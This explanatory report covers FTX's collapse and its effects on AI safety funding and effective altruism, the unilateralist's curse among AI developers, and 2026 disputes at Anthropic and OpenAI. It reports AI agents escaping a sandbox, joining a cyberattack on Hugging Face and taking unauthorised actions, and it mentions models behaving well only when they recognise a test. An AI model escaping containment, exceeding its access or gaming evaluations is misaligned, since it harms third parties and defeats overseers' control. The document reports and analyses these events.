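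### What the bankruptcy estate took back

Grantees who had already received their money could still lose it, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can reclaim some of its past payments for creditors. FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and tried to recover the largest first. According to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*, they collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court and decided that the smallest donations were not worth pursuing. These figures cover every cause, not just AI safety.

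Effective Ventures, the umbrella organisation that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, repaid $26.8 million, which was everything its British and American charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022 (*EV updates*). The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, had spent little of its $1.25 million FTX grant. ARC said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. By 2024 it had returned the grant, less its legal and administrative costs.

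ARC acknowledged that the decision was easy for a group with unspent money and other willing donors. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs an online forum for alignment research, was in a much worse position because it had received around $4 million and spent nearly all of it before the collapse. Lightcone says that it offered FTX's estate a large part of its remaining assets, that the estate refused, and that it ran out of money in early 2023. The estate also sought a subpoena for information about at least $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco (Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023)). Staff at such organisations had to deal with lawyers for a year or more over money they had accepted in good faith.

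### Who replaced the money?

At first the remaining donors became more cautious. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants in November 2022 while it decided how selective to be, though it honoured existing commitments. In January 2023 it announced that the pause had ended about a month earlier. It also invited people who had lost FTX funding to apply, but promised in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* to judge them by its usual standard, which it expected to raise. The fraud was only one reason for the higher standard. The foundation's capital had already shrunk, partly because Meta's shares had fallen, and more people were asking for money.

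Smaller funders were still short of money in 2023. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many people early in their careers, expected to be short $450,000 a month for the next six months. Lightspeed Grants, a new fund with $5 million to give, received about 600 applications.

The tally of grant databases gives these estimates for AI safety spending:

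| Funder | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million | $63.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, mainly financed by Jaan Tallinn | $30 million | $13.2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3 million | $4 million |

Together, these three gave about $80 million in each year, so the growth at Open Philanthropy only offset the fall elsewhere. Other sources added about $30 million in 2024, close to what the Future Fund had given in 2022, and brought the total to $111.2 million. OpenAI and the US National Science Foundation, neither of which belongs to effective altruism, gave about $10 million each. The total excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and several entries are rough estimates.

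### The stake in Anthropic

Bankman-Fried had also invested $500 million in Anthropic when the company was worth $3.4 billion (Axios, *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors*, 2024). By early 2024 the stake was about 8% of the company. In March the estate agreed to sell two-thirds of it for $884 million to 24 buyers, led by an Abu Dhabi investment company (The Block, *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*). It later sold the rest for more than $450 million (Haqshanas, *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*).

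The proceeds from selling FTX's shares in Anthropic went to FTX's creditors, not to AI safety. Anthropic had already received its money, and the sale gives no sign that the company's connection to FTX had tainted it. The buyers included funds managed by Fidelity and the Ford Foundation (Unchained (2024)), which could easily have invested elsewhere. But they were buying shares in a fast-growing company, and might have been more hesitant to give to a small charity with the same connection.

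### What effective altruists said

In December 2022 the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists about the FTX crisis. *FTX community response survey results* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) analysed 1,312 responses. On a ten-point scale, average satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower than respondents remembered it being before the collapse. Among the 951 people who gave both ratings, 43% reported a fall and 4% a rise. About 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38% were less likely to associate with effective altruism. But only 25% said the crisis had given them concerns about effective altruism's principles.

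People who prioritized longtermist causes, which include AI safety, were less concerned than those who prioritized global poverty and mental health. So the part of the movement closest to AI safety seems to have been shaken least, even though it was the part the Future Fund had mainly funded.

Moss and Sleegers also measured the fall in satisfaction using the movement's annual survey, which had opened before FTX collapsed. People who answered after the news were less satisfied than those who answered before it. This was true at every level of commitment, so the difference doesn't seem to arise only because more committed members tend to answer early.

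A second survey a year later, with only 398 respondents, found that average satisfaction had fallen slightly further, from 6.99 to 6.77 (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024, *Updates on community health survey results*). About 39% of respondents had become less engaged over the year, and 29% more engaged. People who answered both surveys remembered being about half a point less satisfied after the collapse than they had said at the time. That error is about as large as the fall measured in 2022, so the fall was probably real but its size is doubtful.

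In the second survey, 304 people gave reasons for their dissatisfaction. Of these, 13% named FTX as a very important reason, and 16% named too much focus on AI and other long-term risks.

Both surveys probably missed many of the people who reacted most strongly, because anyone who had left in disgust was unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about the community. Less committed members also seldom answer. Neither survey covered AI safety researchers who had never been effective altruists, or students who might have joined the field but chose something else.

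### Did recruits stay away?

Most outsiders hardly noticed FTX's connection to effective altruism. In a survey of university students between November 2022 and February 2023, only 13 of the 233 who had come across effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. Among Americans who had heard of the movement, about 1% mentioned FTX. The questions asked what effective altruism was or where people had heard of it, so they could have missed people who thought less of it because of the fraud. Still, AI safety's links to effective altruism can't deter students who have never heard of the movement.

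The movement's own growth did suffer. Its newsletter had gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020, but lost 153 a month between December 2022 and September 2023. New pledges to Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate at least 10% of their income, fell by about 70% in 2023, partly because the organisation did not hold its usual pledge drive that winter. It made that decision partly for legal reasons.

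Measures closer to AI safety careers showed less damage. Figures from 80,000 Hours indicated no large effect. Attendance at effective altruism's main London conference rose in 2023 and attendance at the one near San Francisco fell, but venues and travel funding had also changed. Applications had reportedly not fallen by April 2023. They would be a better measure than attendance, because the organisers choose whom to admit, but the organisers had not published the numbers.

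Pledges fell further than interest in careers, possibly because people who give money or sign a public pledge are endorsing a movement, while someone who wants a job in AI safety may care much more about the subject and the salary. This explanation would also fit the pattern among scientists accused of sexual misconduct, whose distant colleagues kept citing them.

### What did the leaders know?

In early 2023, former colleagues alleged that they had warned leaders of the movement about Bankman-Fried's behaviour years earlier. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the criminal fraud.

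This leaves open whether leaders ignored signs that he was reckless or dishonest. Effective Ventures conceded that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern, but it published no further details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. Its reasons may be sound, but outsiders have to trust a summary written by the organisation under investigation. A public regulator also investigated its British charity (Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024)).

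In the leaders' defence, venture capital firms such as Sequoia and Paradigm put around $2 billion into FTX and had more reason than the leaders to check its accounts. But nobody needs an audit to take a warning about someone's character seriously. The leaders could have accepted Sam Bankman-Fried's donations without holding him up as an example to young people.

Effective Ventures afterwards introduced stricter checks on donors, hired more lawyers and decided to break itself up, so that 80,000 Hours and its other projects would become independent. The break-up addressed a real weakness, because while the charities shared a legal structure, a claim against one threatened projects that had nothing to do with FTX. It does not make the projects less dependent on a few rich people, however. Open Philanthropy supplied 57% of AI safety funding in 2024. When its main donors decided to stop funding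 several smaller areas, Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees affected. Lightcone, which lost support, says the foundation now avoids projects that could harm Moskovitz's reputation (Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*). If so, this is a chilling effect among donors, but nobody has shown how much of it comes from FTX.

### FTX or ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy. Millions of people tried it, and politicians began to ask whether AI was dangerous. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which later became the AI Security Institute. That was roughly four times what the Future Fund had given to AI safety, although not all of it was for research. In late 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million for safety research, and a group of leading AI companies jointly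 announced another $10 million.

The growth of AI safety after 2022 does not show that the fraud was harmless, because the field might have grown faster without it. One test would be to compare AI safety with biosecurity, which had received $30 million from the Future Fund by June 2022 and saw no comparable growth from ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

The size of the financial loss also depends on what the fraud is compared with. Effective altruists had expected several hundred million dollars a year from Bankman-Fried, and the loss was enormous by that standard. But he never came by much of that money honestly, and falling cryptocurrency prices would have reduced his fortune anyway. If he had never started FTX, AI safety would have gone without one unusually generous year of funding and avoided the painful months after it. The lasting financial damage looks small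 by that comparison, and it fell mainly on people who had planned around his promises.

### Have the two communities moved apart?

AI safety has grown well beyond effective altruism. The number of people working on it full-time rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, according to Stephen McAleese's rough counts. There seems to be no comparable total for funding in 2025 or 2026, but by 2024 governments and AI companies were paying for work that had once depended on a few philanthropists. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* also mentions new private donors, such as cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund.

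Some of the distance is only in name. In the second survey, 31% of respondents had stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its ideas and projects, and only 4% had stopped working on all such projects. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, remains a major funder of AI safety. 80,000 Hours, one of the movement's main recruiters, moved closer to the field the same year when it decided to concentrate on advanced AI.

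People had reasons besides the fraud to drop the effective altruist label. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, two of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and had to take him back within days. That gave researchers looking for jobs at AI companies a separate reason to avoid the label.

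## What could one AI developer's act do to safety research?

Sam Bankman-Fried paid for AI safety research but did not build AI. The companies building the most advanced models could harm the field more directly, because any of them could train or release a dangerous system over everyone else's objections. They also employ safety researchers and publish their work, so outsiders would readily see them as insiders. None of them seems to have done anything that the field condemned as widely as geneticists condemned He Jiankui. A forecast must therefore draw on both inference from other fields and the events of 2026, when colleagues strongly criticized some developers' conduct.

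### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five people could each release a dangerous technology, and all five want only what is best for everyone. Even if four decide against it, the fifth can still release it, as *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) points out. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) showed that when each party follows its own judgement in this situation, the act happens more often than it should, because the party most likely to act is the one that most underestimates the harm. Schubert (2022) gives as examples a country deciding on its own to cool the climate and the introduction of rabbits to Australia.

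In the simplest version, the act is harmful and each of *N* parties independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it good. All of them judge correctly with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With ten developers and *p* = 5%, this is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

| Chance that each developer misjudges | 3 developers | 10 developers | 20 developers |
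|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 88% |

For the combined risk across ten developers to fall to 5%, each could err only about once in 200 such decisions. When one did err, the others would usually disagree with it. With ten developers and *p* = 5%, the chance that exactly one misjudges is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9, or about 32%, which is nearly four-fifths of the 40% chance that at least one does. So a field of careful, well-meaning developers could still produce a lone offender whom all the others condemn.

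Real developers do not judge independently, since they read the same papers, hire one another's staff and run similar tests. Suppose all ten share one judgement half the time and otherwise judge separately. The chance of a wrongful act is then 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40%, or about 23%. If they always agreed, it would be 5%. But when developers share a mistake, none of them will object, and all ten may act on it.

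Sharing information can also lower *p* itself. If developers told one another about failed tests and this cut *p* from 5% to 2%, the combined risk for ten independent developers would fall from 40% to 18%. The benefit depends on the information being sound. For example, if a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, everyone who sees the results may be misled in the same way.

The model also assumes good intentions. A company might go ahead with a release it judged harmful overall if it would collect the revenue and bear only a small part of the harm. For commercial developers, *p* should therefore include the chance that they release something they judge harmful, which could make the true risk higher than estimates based on honest mistakes.

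### Should a developer defer to the others?

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", which would discourage parties from acting alone. According to Schubert, a group could decide jointly, deliberate before anyone acts, or expect members to defer to one another. In the simple model, if ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of misjudging a harmful act, the chance that a majority vote would approve it is about three in a million.

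However, a majority can also block good acts. Suppose an act is beneficial but each of ten developers has only a 40% chance of recognising this. If each is free to act alone, at least one will act more than 99% of the time. If they vote, a majority will approve the act only about 17% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without society's consent has usually been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle.

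This objection is a good one against always deferring, but it is weaker against deferring before an irreversible act. Many past mistakes were reversible, but a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, as the release of GPT-4chan showed.

A rule of always deferring would also discourage warnings. Schubert's examples of the curse include leaking information about weapons technology, and anyone who exposes a colleague's secret plan also acts alone. He Jiankui's confidants did not speak out publicly, and such a rule would have given them another reason to stay silent.

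Developers could also reduce the curse without a vote. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because every other bidder valued the item less. A bidder who understands this bids lower. Similarly, a developer who learns that nine others have declined to do something can ask what they noticed. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not apply to all agents, because rational ones can allow for it. But they need to know that others considered and rejected the act, and competing companies often keep such decisions secret.

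*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* suggests that people may already conform more than their own reasoning recommends. If so, a deliberate rule of deference could make them defer too much. Excessive conformity seems less likely among AI developers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and people who start a rival company over such a disagreement probably don't conform too much.

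### Anthropic's pause commitments

A single developer can release a dangerous model but can't stop AI development on its own. Anthropic appealed to this difference in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. According to the critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company still commits to stricter conduct if it is in the lead, and plans at least to match competitors that have strong safety measures.

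The commentary objects that nothing in the new policy would block an unsafe release. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, instead says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's policies always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that existing chatbots can do.

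Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals carried on. But every other developer could make the same argument, and if they all did, none would pause. A collective pause would avoid this problem, and in June 2026 Anthropic called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. That position is consistent with the February change, but outsiders can't tell from it what Anthropic would do if no agreement came.

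Other companies were also loosening their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a report noting that companies that once broadly prohibited military uses of their models had changed course. The physicist Max Tegmark, who runs an AI-risk campaign group, named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among them. So the February change looks more like part of a general trend than one company defying the rest.

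The sharpest criticism came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, in the center's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic told Nolan that it wants companies to compete on safety and that it remains true to its founding vision.

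The signatories included well-known safety researchers such as Geoffrey Irving, but also the psychologist Steven Pinker, three Fields Medal winners, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. The organiser Dan Hendrycks said they "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The statement was newsworthy because such a wide range of people signed it, but for the same reason the number of signatures is a poor measure of what safety researchers think.

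Some critics of the company gave more mixed verdicts. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits it with a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture, and says a company can be the best available and still not good enough. Nate Soares, who signed the statement and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He says he is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone in order to do it more safely than a competitor, but insists that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. Because the field is divided over Anthropic's conduct, that conduct is disputed rather than condemned under the definition used for He Jiankui's experiment.

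### OpenAI's escaped agents and dismissed researchers

In July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox, a test environment meant to have no internet access, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more unauthorised actions, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company stopped some training for two weeks while it strengthened its security, and put its largest planned training run on hold. On 20 September another agent, which should have had no internet access, found a way to reach a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. Its November account, *Managing frontier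 AI risk*, says this pause ended on 1 October and its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

The attack on Hugging Face had no obvious defenders, and OpenAI treated it as a failure. But no one at OpenAI is known to have chosen it, so the conduct people could condemn is the weak containment, as with the British test that summer. Kahn thought the September escape showed that OpenAI's earlier improvements were insufficient. Reaction to the first pause was partly favourable. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, said OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. The pauses were close to the opposite of a condemned act, since OpenAI stopped its own work without waiting for its rivals.

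Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the non-profit OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In an open letter, the three worried that their dismissals would make colleagues afraid to speak and might be used to justify giving outside auditors less access.

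OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not published the details. The two sides dispute both what happened and whether it was right, so outsiders have little basis for condemning either. If colleagues did become afraid to talk to auditors, that would be a chilling effect, but the evidence of this fear comes from the dismissed researchers.

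### Where the comparison with biology fails

Safety researchers who want to study the strongest AI models need access from the companies that built them, so one company's response to a scandal could stop research elsewhere. Psychedelic research was similarly vulnerable because it depended on Sandoz for LSD, whereas biologists can use CRISPR without He Jiankui's permission.

A dispute in June 2026 showed how much control a developer has. AI in 15 (2026) reports that Anthropic had restricted the use of its new model, Fable, for frontier AI research and had silently substituted something else for the full model. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, a non-profit AI laboratory, called this appalling. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, accused the company of keeping research access for itself while sabotaging others. Anthropic soon agreed to tell users when the restriction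 applied, but did not lift it. Judging by this one account, the secrecy came closer to being generally condemned than anything else a developer deliberately did that year, while the restriction itself remained disputed.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give outside researchers some protection. The French company Mistral, which publishes such models, told Axios that it is also a risk to let a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. But open models don't help a researcher who needs to examine a company's unreleased system.

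NIH could stop much of American virology by withholding grants, but governments have less of this control over AI developers, which get their money from investors and customers. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares on 19 November, hundreds of times the estimated amount that outside funders spent on AI safety in all of 2024. A ban on public grants would hardly affect such a company, but it could badly hurt academics who study its models.

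However, governments can restrict a model directly. In June 2026 the American government ordered restrictions on Claude Fable 5, days after its release on 9 June. The restrictions had ended by 6 July, according to the title of an issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. An order that kept everyone from using a model would probably also stop outside safety research on it, much as the 2014 pause on virus research stopped work on seasonal flu. Exempting safety research would be difficult, because testing whether a model can do something dangerous often means getting it to try.

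Developers can cause the same kind of delay themselves. During OpenAI's September pause, an employee whose job was to prepare for self-improving AI said that the company had stopped all use of its most capable models. Safety researchers who wanted to study those models presumably had to wait too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that after the July attack, many of the company's workloads stayed paused until it could move them to more secure systems, and that it moved safety and alignment work first. This limited the delay to safety research, but a developer can do this only if it plans for it.

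He Jiankui's critics mostly worked at other universities, but many of the people best able to judge an AI developer's plans work for that developer. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and the company now has more than 5,000 employees. Safety staff may learn about a dangerous plan before anyone else and be able to stop it. But if they object publicly, they risk their jobs and perhaps valuable shares. After a condemned act, outsiders might hold them responsible even if they had argued against it, because only the company would have records of what they said.

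Commercial competition could limit or increase the damage. Like the closest rivals of disgraced software firms, an AI company with a good safety record might gain from a competitor's scandal by attracting its customers and researchers. But if the act gave the offender a large technical lead, rivals might cut their own safeguards to catch up. Journals denied He Jiankui much of the credit he wanted by refusing to publish his paper, but an AI company doesn't need that recognition if customers want to buy its model.

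### Effects on trust and recruitment

The effects of a clearly condemned act by an AI developer can only be inferred, and they would depend heavily on which company committed it. Anthropic presents itself as a safety company, so such an act by Anthropic would probably damage the reputation of AI safety more than the same act by a developer without that image. The general public would probably be quicker than expert funders to blame independent laboratories.

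Some safety researchers are already trying to make that distinction clear to the public. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". This is boundary-work of the kind Gieryn described, but it began before any disaster, whereas geneticists mostly disowned He Jiankui after the fact. It could protect independent researchers if Anthropic later does something terrible, but it could also stigmatise members of Anthropic's safety staff who disagree with its policies.

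Such stigma would be hard to measure because some people dislike safety advocacy regardless of any scandal. Anthropic warned investors that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). If hostility to safety researchers rose after a scandal, some of it might come from people who had opposed them all along.

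The evidence on recruitment consists mainly of individual decisions and testimony. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports Anthropic's reply that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. Coxon later spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside the company's headquarters. Adler said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to cause a fatal catastrophe. But one departure from a company of thousands cannot show a trend, and Adler's acquaintances are not a representative sample. Signing a statement against a company also differs from refusing to work with it. Only a survey of the same safety researchers before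 and after such an event could show how many had changed where they were willing to work.

After a condemned act, safety researchers would probably be more likely to change employer than to leave the field, because they can often pursue similar questions at a rival company, a charity or a government institute. A virologist who wanted to avoid the dispute over dangerous flu viruses had to give up the subject. Coxon kept campaigning about AI risk after he resigned. Students who have not yet chosen a field are harder to predict. Some might avoid anything connected to the offender, while others might join because the act had convinced them that the danger was real.

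### Effects on collaboration and funding

Collaboration between companies may be more fragile than recruitment. OpenAI had to share sensitive information with METR to let it investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. A developer that feared blame or leaks after a scandal could end such work by refusing access. Its safety staff would still have jobs, but other researchers would learn less from its failures.

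Competition law may also discourage cooperation, as it did in the chemical industry after Bhopal. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the competition experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

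The lawsuit gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to advise against the joint decisions that would best counter the unilateralist's curse, though it does not show that cooperation on safety is illegal. Telling rivals about an accident is probably safer legally than agreeing with them to slow down, and it could still make mistakes less likely.

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could warn one developer about a failure another has already had. They would do less about a deliberate act, since a company that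 expects condemnation has little reason to announce its plans.

A condemned act could also bring safety research more money. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation, although company leaders' calls for a slowdown contributed. Attention does not automatically bring funding, but the British government set up its AI taskforce within months of ChatGPT's release. Safety research may also fare better than gene therapy did after Jesse Gelsinger's death, which made a treatment look less promising, whereas an AI disaster would make prevention look more urgent.

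The new money might not reach the people the scandal hurt. A developer under pressure would probably spend first on its own security and monitoring, as OpenAI did after July, and a government might fund a new official institute rather than existing charities. Donors could also stop giving if they concluded that safety researchers had helped to build the system that did the damage. That would be unfair to researchers who had never worked with the developer, but it might be reasonable for those whose work had made the system possible.
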